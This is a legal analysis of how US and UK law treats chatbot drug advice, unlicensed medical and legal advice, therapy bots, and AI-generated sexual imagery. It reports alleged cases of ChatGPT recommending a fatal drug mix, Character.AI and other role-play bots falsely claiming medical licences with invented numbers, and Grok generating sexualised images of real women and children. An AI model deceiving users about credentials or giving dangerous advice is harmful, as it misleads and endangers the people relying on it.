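Harm reduction means advice that makes drug use less dangerous for people who will use drugs anyway, such as a warning not to mix sedatives with alcohol. The federal offences contain no exception for it, but one is hardly needed, because giving a warning isn't selling a drug or helping a dealer. Harm reduction can be hard to tell apart from dosing advice. If a user asks for the largest safe dose, the answer may stop him from taking more, or persuade him to take that much. Federal drug law barely addresses the difference, so people harmed by bad advice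 have to rely on state law.

### The death of Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. His parents, Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 12 May 2026. They say he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and later asked it about taking drugs safely. They allege that ChatGPT at first refused and warned him of the dangers, but began giving specific guidance after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, according to Dataconomy's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT advice allegedly led to son’s overdose* (2026).

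The parents allege that on the day of their son's overdose, ChatGPT "actively recommended" mixing the sedative Xanax with kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects, and suggested that he could add the antihistamine Benadryl (complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) reports that ChatGPT allegedly offered Xanax to treat nausea caused by the kratom, and that the combination of kratom, Xanax and alcohol killed him.

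The parents' claims against OpenAI include wrongful death and failure to warn of lethal drug combinations. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) reports that they also accuse the company of deliberately removing safety measures to keep users engaged. Their complaint describes ChatGPT as an unlicensed medical adviser and a "drug coach", according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*. No jury has ruled on these allegations.

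Bloomberg Law also quotes a comment on the case that ChatGPT "would be behind bars today" if it had been a person. That is doubtful under federal drug law, because a friend who gave the same advice would not have sold anything or helped a dealer. Prosecutors would more likely consider manslaughter, which would require proof that the friend was far more than careless. The parents' civil claims do not depend on this comparison.

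OpenAI's argument in the Florida shooting cases about the criminal use of factual information would not help it much here, because Nelson was himself the victim and his parents say the information was false. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* is a better precedent for OpenAI, since the plaintiffs there also fell ill after trusting bad advice, in their case from a mushroom guide. But the guide gave every reader the same text, whereas ChatGPT allegedly told Nelson what to take for his own nausea.

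### When the user reveals a purpose

The bomb and drug statutes both depend heavily on purpose, which a general question seldom reveals. A nurse, a novelist and a person with an addiction may all ask which sedatives are dangerous together, and a miner and a bomber may both ask about explosives.

A user's stated purpose matters more under federal weapons law than under federal drug law. If he says that he is planning a bombing, anyone who knowingly gives him instructions commits a serious federal crime, and a model's refusal protects both the public and the company. If he says that he is going to get high tonight, that makes little difference under federal drug law to someone who tells him which mixtures could kill him, and a refusal may leave him without the warning. The pressure to refuse him comes mostly from private lawsuits like the one over Nelson's death. Refusing would only partly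 answer that complaint, because Nelson's parents blame OpenAI both for what ChatGPT recommended and for failing to warn their son.

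## Medical, legal and other licensed advice

Sam Nelson's parents call ChatGPT an unlicensed medical adviser. Licensing laws fit that accusation better than drug laws do, since many licensing laws require no proof of what anyone at the company knew or intended. A regulator still has to show that the company did work reserved for doctors or falsely claimed to be allowed to do it, which is the issue in the best-known case so far.

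### Doing the work and claiming the licence

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act of 1985 forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practise medicine or to "hold forth" as authorised to practise it, whether by using a title such as "physician" or in some other way. Someone who displays a fake diploma and takes appointments breaks the Act before treating anybody, and an unlicensed healer who is honest about his lack of training breaks it when he diagnoses a patient.

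It is easier for a regulator to prove that a company's chatbot falsely claimed to be a doctor than to prove that it did a doctor's work. For the false claim, the regulator needs the conversation and the state's register of doctors. To prove that the chatbot did a doctor's work, the regulator has to show that an answer was a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation and not general information. Lawyers could dispute at length which of these describes a reply to someone who has taken eight painkillers and asks about taking two more.

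Users also lose very little when chatbots are stopped from making false claims, such as inventing licence numbers, but many would miss being able to discuss symptoms with one. California's legislature restricted only the false claims. Since January 2026, its Assembly Bill 489 has barred AI developers and deployers from using terms that imply that a licensed person is giving health advice, and the state's health licensing boards can enforce it.

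### A psychiatrist called Emilie

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a department investigator opened a free account on Character.AI and searched for "psychiatry". He chose Emilie from the many characters that came up. Her description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April the character had had about 45,500 interactions with users.

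The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The character, Emilie, mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether it could assess him to see if medication would help, and it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It said it had a degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and registration in Britain. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed a licence there too and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid number for a doctor.

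The department sued Character Technologies in the state's Commonwealth Court on 1 May 2026. It treats the character's words as the company's conduct, and accuses the company of practising medicine unlawfully by letting a character talk to the public while presenting itself as a licensed doctor. A clinic that presented an untrained man as a doctor would certainly be responsible for what he told patients. Character Technologies can reply that its users create the characters and that nobody at the company wrote that Emilie had a licence. But the company built the model that produced the licence number, so Section 230 would probably not cover the claim at the centre of this case, even if it covers a description that a user wrote.

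Character.AI declined to comment on Pennsylvania's lawsuit but said that disclaimers on its site describe the characters as invented and their words as fiction (Levy, 2026, *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI*). The disclaimers also warn users against relying on a character for professional advice.

The argument that the claim to a Pennsylvania licence was part of a story is a serious defence. An actor who plays a surgeon on television does not hold himself out as a surgeon, and the investigator had created a character of his own for the conversation, as role-players do. But an actor does not answer viewers who write in about their own depression. A court could find that the claim stopped being part of the story when a user who had described symptoms asked whether it was true.

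The department asks only for an order to stop, not for damages or a fine. The Act allows such an order without evidence of harm to any individual, and the court must grant one if it finds unlawful practice. The petition doesn't specify what the company would have to change. Filtering out claims to hold a licence might be enough, or the company might choose to delete every doctor character on the site. No court appears to have ruled on the petition as of early December 2026.

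More cases may follow. White (2026), in *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots*, reports that in February the department assigned investigators to look for such bots, and that officials hinted at further action.

### Which chatbots claim to be doctors

The news organisation Spotlight PA (2026) repeated the state's experiment in June. According to Insurance Journal's *Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (2026), a reporter picked ten popular companion and role-playing services, chose or created a doctor character on each, listed some symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. On five (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI), the character gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna", a ready-made character with more than 37,000 "connectors", gave the number 12345.

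In the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini did not claim to be licensed. This was one reporter's test with few conversations, so it can't show that they never do. But it suggests that companies can train models not to claim false credentials, or at least that models don't inevitably claim them.

Replika was more cautious at first. Its character said it could not give advice and recommended a healthcare provider, and it gave a licence number only after the reporter told the character that it was a doctor. A company could fairly argue that a user who gives that instruction knows the answer is made up. Talkie has less excuse, because its users talk to a doctor character that someone else created.

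Kindroid explained that a model playing a physician makes up a plausible licence number just as it would make up a patient's history, and that it has no access to the medical board's register. This accurately describes how language models work, but it is a weak legal defence because the Pennsylvania Act does not require the speaker to know that the claim is false.

The article also quotes Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, who doubts that disclaimers get through to users. She co-wrote a study in which physicians judged that common language models reached an accurate diagnosis about 76 per cent of the time, and she puts their error rate at more than double that of an average doctor. Accuracy matters to patients and to a court hearing an injury claim, but it would matter much less in a licensing case, since an unlicensed practitioner breaks the law even when the diagnosis is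 right.

### Legal advice

In 1999 a federal judge in Dallas held that selling Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked users questions and filled in legal forms for them, was the unlicensed practice of law in Texas. Within months the state legislature changed the definition so that books and software do not count as practising law if they state clearly that they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court then set the ruling aside. The provider of a chatbot with a prominent disclaimer has a good argument that the exemption applies, though the legislators were thinking of forms and manuals.

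A suit filed in Chicago in March 2026 tests the same idea against a general-purpose model. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America alleges that a woman who had settled a disability claim against it used ChatGPT to try to reopen the case, and that OpenAI thereby practised law in Illinois without a licence. The insurer says it has had to spend money answering her filings.

If ChatGPT really applied the law to her dispute and drafted documents for a court, it came closer to doing a lawyer's work than it does in most conversations. But the insurer's case is weaker because it was her opponent. Legislators wrote these laws mainly to protect clients from incompetent advisers, and she may be quite satisfied with the help. A court may doubt that the laws also protect the other side from the cost of a lawsuit.

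### New York's bill

S7263, a bill written by New York State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, would eliminate several of these arguments. *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026) summarizes its main provisions.

The central clause bars a chatbot's "proprietor" from letting it give a "substantive" response that would be the unauthorised practice of a licensed profession, or of law, if a human gave it. A court would ask whether a person giving the same answer would have broken the licensing law, which in New York makes unlicensed practice a felony, so it would not need to decide whether software can practise medicine. It would still have to decide what counts as practice. A neighbour who says that wine and acetaminophen don't mix is not practising medicine, so a chatbot should be able to say it too.

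The New York rule would also require proprietors to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI system, but this disclaimer would not shield them from liability. Texas took nearly the opposite view of disclaimers on legal software. Character.AI's main public defence, which relies on disclaimers, would give it little protection under the New York rule.

The definition of "proprietor" covers any company that owns, operates or deploys the chatbot and excludes developers that only license the underlying technology to others. OpenAI would therefore be liable for ChatGPT. If a pharmacy chain built a help-desk chatbot on OpenAI's model, the chain, not OpenAI, would be liable, even though OpenAI's training largely determines how the model handles questions about medicines. The exclusion gives deployers a strong reason to demand contractual protection from developers or to restrict what their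 chatbots discuss.

Finally, the bill would let people sue for actual damages, and for lawyers' fees if the violation was wilful. Yolin sees this as the real departure from New York's existing approach, because plaintiffs would not have to wait for a regulator, though she doubts that the bill would do much to curb unlicensed practice. It would still help some injured people. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Under a law like S7263, someone in his position could argue that a person who gave him that advice would have been practising medicine, without having to prove that OpenAI had been careless.

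*NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes a narrower bill, under which users could still get general information and advice as long as the chatbot does not present it as coming from a licensed professional. The clauses that Yolin describes contain no such condition. Judges usually follow a statute's text over its sponsor's explanation, so a cautious company would have to plan for the wider reading unless the legislature wrote Gonzalez's limit into the bill. The bill had advanced in the Senate by March 2026 and does not appear to have become law since.

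### Bans on therapy chatbots

Mental health is the only field in which many states have already acted. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The differences between three of these laws show that "ban" describes them only loosely.

Illinois has one of the broadest laws on AI in therapy, enacted in August 2025. It bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work but may not let it communicate with clients as a therapist or make therapeutic decisions by itself. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that are not presented as therapy.

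Nevada's law, also from 2025, forbids AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide mental health care, and from offering a system specifically programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a human did it. The words "specifically programmed" matter for general-purpose models because a model like ChatGPT was not built as a therapist, even if people use it as one.

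Tennessee's 2026 law is narrower still. It prohibits developers and deployers from advertising or representing that an AI system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional. The law does not stop a company that makes no such claim from letting its model talk to depressed users.

Suppose a man tells a general-purpose chatbot that his marriage is ending and he can't sleep, and the chatbot talks with him about it for an hour. Tennessee's law does not apply unless the chatbot or the company claims professional ability. Nevada's probably doesn't either. In Illinois the outcome depends on whether the company was "offering therapy", and the company can point out that it offered a general assistant. These bans most affect companies that openly sell a therapy bot, including any that have tested one carefully. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot may face much less legal risk for the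 same conversation because it promises less.

### Chiles v. Salazar

Any rule about who may give advice in words must comply with the First Amendment. The leading case is *Chiles v. Salazar*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided by eight votes to one on 31 March 2026. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, challenged the state's 2019 ban on conversion therapy for minors, meaning attempts to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. She used only conversation, not drugs or physical methods. The lower courts had treated the law as a rule about professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally, and had asked only whether it was reasonable.

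Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion rejected that approach. He wrote that Chiles only speaks with her clients, and that calling her words a "treatment" does not turn them into conduct. The law also favoured one viewpoint, because it let counsellors support a teenager's gender transition but not help one who wanted to move away from a transgender identity. The Court almost never allows laws that discriminate between viewpoints. It sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a much stricter test.

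Colorado argued that states have always regulated substandard care. Gorsuch answered that licensing laws traditionally concern a professional's qualifications and do not dictate her opinions. Malpractice suits also differ from Colorado's law, because a patient has to prove that a breach of duty injured him, while the state could fine Chiles or take away her licence without showing any injury. Colorado conceded that life coaches, who need no licence, could lawfully give the advice that it forbade Chiles to give.

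Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result but wrote that a law regulating what doctors and counsellors say without favouring one side of a debate would raise "a different and more difficult question". She reasoned that medical care usually involves speech, so rules about care will often refer to what is said, and many such rules pose little danger of official censorship. She suggested that strict scrutiny might not apply to them.

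Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, thought the Court should have decided the case on the basis that Chiles was treating children as a licensed professional. Nobody disputed that Colorado may regulate the treatments its licensees provide, and Jackson argued that a treatment should not be exempt just because it consists of words. She relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), where the Court let Pennsylvania require doctors to give patients certain information before an abortion, because the rule affected their speech only as part of practising medicine. She predicted that the majority's approach would be unworkable.

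Yale Journal on Regulation's *Chiles v. Salazar* reads the decision as leaving malpractice suits and case-by-case professional discipline intact. It notes that free-speech doctrine tends to tolerate compensation for a specific injury more readily than licensing schemes, criminal penalties or injunctions. That helps S7263, which would let injured people recover actual damages, more than it helps Pennsylvania, which is seeking an injunction and has named no injured user. However, a false claim to be a doctor is easier to punish than sincere advice.

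### The Third Circuit on medical licences

Five months later, a federal appeals court considered a question similar to the one Kagan had left open. New Jersey requires doctors to hold a New Jersey licence before they treat or advise a patient in the state, even by video. Shannon MacDonald, a cancer specialist in Massachusetts, had treated a boy for a rare cancer when he was 18 months old. He is now a teenager in New Jersey, and his family wanted to consult her remotely if his annual scans showed anything worrying. She and a neurosurgeon in Pittsburgh argued that the state was requiring them to pay for permission to talk to patients.

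In *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners*, Judge Hardiman (2026) agreed with the doctors on nearly every preliminary point. He accepted that their advice is speech and that the law is content-based, because an unlicensed doctor violates it by conveying a particular message, a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. He also accepted that the law did not regulate conduct with only an incidental effect on speech, since the doctors might never perform any procedure on the patients they advised.

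Those findings would normally have led to strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Hardiman declined to apply it because of the history of medical licensing. In 1518, Henry VIII gave London's physicians the power to license their profession, which then involved almost nothing except observing, talking and prescribing. New York and New Jersey had licensing laws before the Revolution. Most states repealed theirs in the early nineteenth century, but by 1898 every state had one again, and courts applied them to people who only gave advice, such as a food-store owner who told customers what was causing their ailments. Hardiman concluded from this record that licensing and free speech have coexisted for well over a century.

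He then applied intermediate scrutiny and found that New Jersey's law passed. The doctors already held licences elsewhere, and the extra burden was a few hundred dollars in fees, some paperwork and a wait of up to about three months.

Hardiman acknowledges that officials rarely enforced the early laws and that some of those laws only stopped unlicensed practitioners from suing for their fees. But he relies mainly on the later record, which is strong.

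### A ban on medical advice from chatbots

A state might prohibit chatbots from giving medical advice unless a licensed doctor approves each answer. If courts treat a model's output as speech, *Chiles* rules out the state's easiest defense, that medical advice is only conduct. But the decision would not itself invalidate the ban, because the ban takes no side in any medical debate. A law that let chatbots recommend vaccines but not question them would be much harder to defend.

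The state's best authority would be *MacDonald*. Hardiman wrote that unlicensed people may still join national conversations about medicine "even if they cannot convey medical advice or diagnoses to individual patients". A chatbot's explanation of how ibuprofen works belongs with the public conversation, even though only one user reads it. But if the model uses her age, symptoms and other medicines to tell her what she probably has, the answer looks like what the food-store owner did. A ban limited to individual diagnosis and treatment would be much easier to defend than one covering health information in general. Hardiman expressly left open how much other speech the tradition covers.

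The comparison with New Jersey's doctors fails because the burdens differ. MacDonald could get a licence by filling in forms, but no board will license a chatbot, so for the model's maker the rule is a prohibition. Under intermediate scrutiny, the company could argue that accuracy testing or mandatory warnings would protect patients while restricting much less speech. The state could fairly reply that people with no medical training are also shut out, since medical school is a far heavier burden than New Jersey's forms, and that licensing laws are not generally considered unconstitutional for stopping them from diagnosing strangers.

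New York's bill, S7263, would face a somewhat different test. In *Brokamp v. James* (2023), the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind New York's federal trial courts, held that a licensing law for counsellors was content-neutral because it depended on the therapeutic purpose of the conversation. Hardiman distinguished that decision, but both courts asked roughly the same question, so the difference may matter less for the bill than whether the word "substantive" is clear enough for a company to follow.

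Under either ruling, a state can more easily prohibit a false claim to hold a licence. Fraud has never had protection, and giving a false licence number to someone seeking treatment comes close to fraud. The Supreme Court does protect some lies, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) it struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, but Emilie's makers would do better to argue that she was plainly a fictional character.

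### When software becomes a medical device

Under federal law, the Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The agency judges intent from the company's advertising, labelling, design and sales methods, and doesn't need evidence of anyone's private thoughts. An app that its maker advertises as detecting skin cancer from photographs is therefore a device, while a chatbot offered for essays, recipes and travel plans usually isn't, even if millions of people also ask it about their moles.

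The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software from the legal definition of a medical device. The exclusions cover programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle and have no connection to diagnosis or treatment. They also cover certain programs that give recommendations to health professionals, provided that the professional can review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely on the software. A chatbot that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for the second exclusion. It stays outside device law mainly because of what its maker says it is for.

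A disclaimer helps a company under federal law, although S7263 would make it nearly useless as a defense to a lawsuit. When OpenAI launched a health section of ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The more a company promotes such features, the harder that position is to maintain, because a regulator can compare the disclaimer with the product's design and advertising.

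In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims over the safety of devices that have been through the FDA's full premarket approval. A chatbot without that approval has no such protection from injury suits or state licensing laws, which is a disadvantage for companies that stay outside device law.

### Utah's supervised exception

A 2024 Utah law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree to relax particular state rules while a company tests a product under supervision. Under such an agreement, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could act without them.

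This arrangement is the closest any state has come to giving an AI system a medical licence. As with a new doctor, the permission covers defined work, supervision is strictest at the beginning, and the state can end the arrangement. It also weakens the objection that chatbot makers have no way to comply with licensing laws, at least in states willing to copy it.

The method suits a narrow product much better than a general-purpose model. Utah could agree on a list of medicines and check the renewals one by one, but it could not write such a list for a model that users can ask about any drug, or about a divorce. A state can also waive only its own rules, so a product whose maker openly intends it to treat patients must still comply with federal device law.

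## Obscenity and sexual images

An image generator that draws an illegal picture has made something illegal, whereas a chatbot that explains how a bomb works has not built a bomb. Older laws on sexual images depend mainly on what a picture shows, while newer ones depend more on whether the person in it is real and agreed to it. The newer laws fit AI better because they protect an identifiable victim and don't require a jury to judge a picture by local standards.

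### The Miller test

The Supreme Court set the current US test for obscenity in *Miller v. California* (1973), a case about a man who had posted unrequested brochures for sex books. A work is obscene only if it meets three conditions:

1. The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex.
2. The work shows sexual conduct that the applicable law specifically defines, and does so in a patently offensive way.
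3. The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Most sexual images of adults, and nearly all simple nudity, do not meet this test and are protected speech. Text can also be obscene, but prosecutions over text alone are rare.

Jurors judge the first two conditions by the standards of their own community. The Court did not want people in Maine or Mississippi to have to accept whatever Las Vegas or New York tolerates. For the third condition, *Pope v. Illinois* (1987) requires jurors to ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work, so the standard does not vary from place to place.

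Community standards were already awkward for businesses that served customers at a distance. In *United States v. Thomas* (1996), a couple in California ran a members-only computer bulletin board with sexual pictures, and a jury in Memphis convicted them under Tennessee's standards. The Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions, noting that the couple could have turned away members from stricter places. Appeals courts have since disagreed about which standard applies online. The Ninth Circuit applied a national standard to obscene emails in *United States v. Kilbride* (2009), and the Eleventh Circuit declined to follow it the next year.

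An AI company could take the Sixth Circuit's advice by geofencing its image generator, but it would have to know the standards of every place where it has users, and no list of those standards exists. The couple also knew which pictures they were offering and could have compared them with what Memphis would accept. The company can't do this in advance because its model creates pictures only when users ask for them.

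The test also assumes a work with an audience. If a model draws a picture for one user, jurors have to decide how their community would regard something no one else was meant to see. It is also unclear what would count as "the work as a whole." A publisher can defend an explicit illustration by pointing to the rest of the novel. If a user is writing a novel with a chatbot's help, the company might argue that the whole conversation is the work, but a filter that checks one picture at a time can't judge it that way. Federal prosecutors seldom bring obscenity cases over images of adults, so these problems remain mostly theoretical.

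### Who makes, sends and keeps the picture

Liability under obscenity law depends on what a person does with the material. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the state could not punish a man merely for having obscene films at home. Later cases refused to extend that right to selling, mailing or transporting obscene material. Applying these rules to an AI image therefore requires working out who produced, distributed and possessed it, which depends on where the model runs.

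| Where the model runs | Producer | Distributor | Possessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the user's own computer | The user | Nobody, until the user sends the image | The user |
| On a company's servers, replying privately | The user, and arguably the company | Arguably the company, which sends the image to the user | The user, and the company if it stores a copy |
| On a company's servers, posting publicly | The user, and arguably the company | The company's bot account and anyone who reposts | Everyone who saves a copy |

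In the first case the developer only supplied a program, much as a camera maker supplies a camera. The company's position is weaker in the other two because its machines generated the image and sent it. Its main protection is the rule in *Smith v. California* that a bookseller can't be convicted without knowing what the material contains. A company that has never looked at an image will usually lack that knowledge, but it can gain it from its own filters or users' complaints. *Stanley* doesn't help the company because it protects possession in a home, not in a data centre.

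### Sexual images of children

US law treats sexual images of real children much more severely. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that states may ban them even if they are not obscene, because making them requires the abuse of a child. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) then allowed states to punish people for possessing them at home.

Congress tried in 1996 to extend the federal ban to images that only "appear to be" of a minor. The Supreme Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), reasoning that a wholly computer-made image records no crime and has no victim in its production. The government had argued that such images encourage abusers, help them groom children and make it harder to prosecute people who hold real ones. The Court found these links too indirect to justify banning speech that was neither obscene nor a record of abuse. It did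 not rule on a separate provision covering altered pictures of identifiable children, and appeals courts have since upheld convictions under it. A sexual image that an AI tool makes from a real child's photograph can therefore be banned under *Ferber*, even if it is not obscene.

In 2003 Congress returned to obscenity law to address sexual images of invented children. Section 1466A of Title 18 covers obscene depictions of minors in any form, including drawings, and expressly does not require the minor to exist. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit rejected a challenge from a man convicted of receiving anime images. Hall Approved's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* reports that he argued no real child appeared in them, and that the court answered that obscenity is unprotected whether the child is real or fictional.

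The leading AI case concerns Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. According to the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), Meta reported in 2023 that an Instagram user had sent images that looked computer-made to a minor and explained how he had created them. Prosecutors allege that Anderegg ran Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator, on his own laptop with added software and refined the results with prompts. They charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending them to a child under sixteen. They concede that the images show no actual child and can't be linked to one.

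The trial judge dismissed the possession charge because of *Stanley* and let the others stand. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit affirmed. The judges acknowledged that AI images are now almost indistinguishable from photographs of real abuse and that this strains the older precedents, but wrote that "we are not free to redraw them ourselves". One judge wrote in a concurrence that courts would benefit from new Supreme Court guidance, according to *7th Circuit* (Mealey's, 2026). Calvert also argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026) that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

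The ruling applies only to Anderegg's possession at home of obscene images in which no real child appears, and he still faces the other three charges. Someone who generates such an image on his own computer produces and possesses it at almost the same moment, so under the ruling he may have a constitutional right to keep a picture that it was a crime to make. The appeal covered only possession, so the Seventh Circuit did not decide whether *Stanley* also protects a person who makes such an image purely for himself.

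The government's concession may matter in later cases. In 2023, researchers at Stanford found known abuse images in a large public dataset that developers had used to train versions of Stable Diffusion. A prosecutor could argue that pictures from such a model do have victims, because real abuse contributed to them. This would be hard to prove for a particular image, since it is difficult to show which training pictures influenced it, but the argument, if accepted, would undermine the premise on which *Free Speech Coalition* rests.

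None of this gives a company a reason to let its model produce such images. A company can't rely on the protection for private possession at home, producing and distributing the images are still crimes, and a filter can't reliably distinguish an invented child from an altered photograph of a real one. The law also creates a problem for companies that want to test their safeguards, because section 1466A has no express exception for testers. A tester who deliberately gets a model to generate such an image might have knowingly produced it.

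### The Take It Down Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether or not the images are obscene. It also covers fakes that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real picture. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the person had not voluntarily exposed in public what it depicts, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor.

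The Act's second part applies to platforms and took effect on 19 May 2026. Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) explains that a covered platform must give people a way to report such images, including deepfakes, and must remove them and any copies within 48 hours. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces these rules. Newsroom America reports that the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites on 20 May, and the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invites victims to report platforms that miss the deadline. The Act protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith, so when a report is doubtful, deleting the image is safer for the company.

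Neither part was written for a company that generates images. The crime is publishing, so a man who makes a fake of his colleague and keeps it to himself has not committed it. It is doubtful that a chatbot company "publishes" an image by sending it only to the user who asked for it, though a prosecutor could argue that delivering it to anyone other than the victim is enough. That argument is much stronger if the company's own bot posts the image publicly, but the prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody at the company knew what the bot was posting.

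The removal duty applies to services that mainly provide a forum for material from users, and to those that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. A social network is plainly covered, and a website that exists to undress people in photographs might be. A general-purpose chatbot that talks to each user privately probably isn't. A covered platform has to remove an image only after somebody reports it, and the Act does not require the platform to stop its model from making another.

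### Grok

In late December 2025 the social network X, part of the same group as the AI company xAI, introduced a feature that let users edit pictures with xAI's chatbot Grok. Many users asked it to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and some asked it to do the same to children. Grok answered many of these requests publicly. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites an estimate that the feature produced about three million photorealistic sexualised images in its first eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The estimate is an extrapolation, and many sexualised images are legal, but even a small illegal share would be a very large number of images.

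X first limited the feature to paying subscribers. In mid-January it said it would stop all users from using Grok to edit pictures of real people so that they appear in revealing clothing. It also said it would use geofencing to block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear where such images are illegal. A June investigation reported by IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) found explicit material still on the service. xAI says that its image tool has "rigorous protections", according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

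In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation in January 2026 and sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop. The federal removal duty would not take effect for another four months, and federal prosecutors do not appear to have charged the company under the publishing offence. Police have focused on users. Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt describes several arrests over sexual images of children, some made after X itself filed reports.

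Victims have sued xAI. The Minnesota brief lists a class action in California by five children, two suits by Arkansas families and one by a British member of Parliament who had criticised the company's owner, Elon Musk. According to the brief, SpaceX, now xAI's parent, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for these and other legal claims. xAI has begun suing users, alleging that they evaded its safeguards. These suits support its position that the user is the real producer, but they also draw attention to how users got past the safeguards.

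### Britain and the European Union

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly once they know of it. No one has to prove that X wanted the images or that an employee saw them. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases can ask a court to have the site blocked.

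CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that Ofcom welcomed X's January restrictions but kept its case open. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, began a separate inquiry. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that, by October, Ofcom had also found unverified accounts could sometimes reach age-restricted pornography on X. X fixed this, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision, so the system is not obviously faster than a lawsuit.

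The British Act does not cover every chatbot. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that an AI image shared on a social network counts as user content, like a photograph. But a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with it, it does not search several websites and it can't generate pornography. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that the law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots. Ofcom could therefore more easily pursue X for spreading Grok's images than xAI for making them.

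Parliament has tried to fill the gap with criminal law. Since February 2026 it has been an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, even if nobody publishes it. That offence is aimed mainly at the person who makes or requests the image, not at the company whose model generates it. The government's Crime and Policing legislation also targets tools. It makes it a crime to make, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted for producing sexual images of children, and ministers promised during the Grok affair to use it against "nudification" tools as well. It also allows authorised testers to check models without breaking the law, which the American statute does not.

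The words "made or adapted" are important for general-purpose models. The developers of Stable Diffusion would have a good defence because they did not make it to generate abuse images, but someone who adapted a copy for that purpose would not. Anyone who then passed that copy to others would be supplying a prohibited tool.

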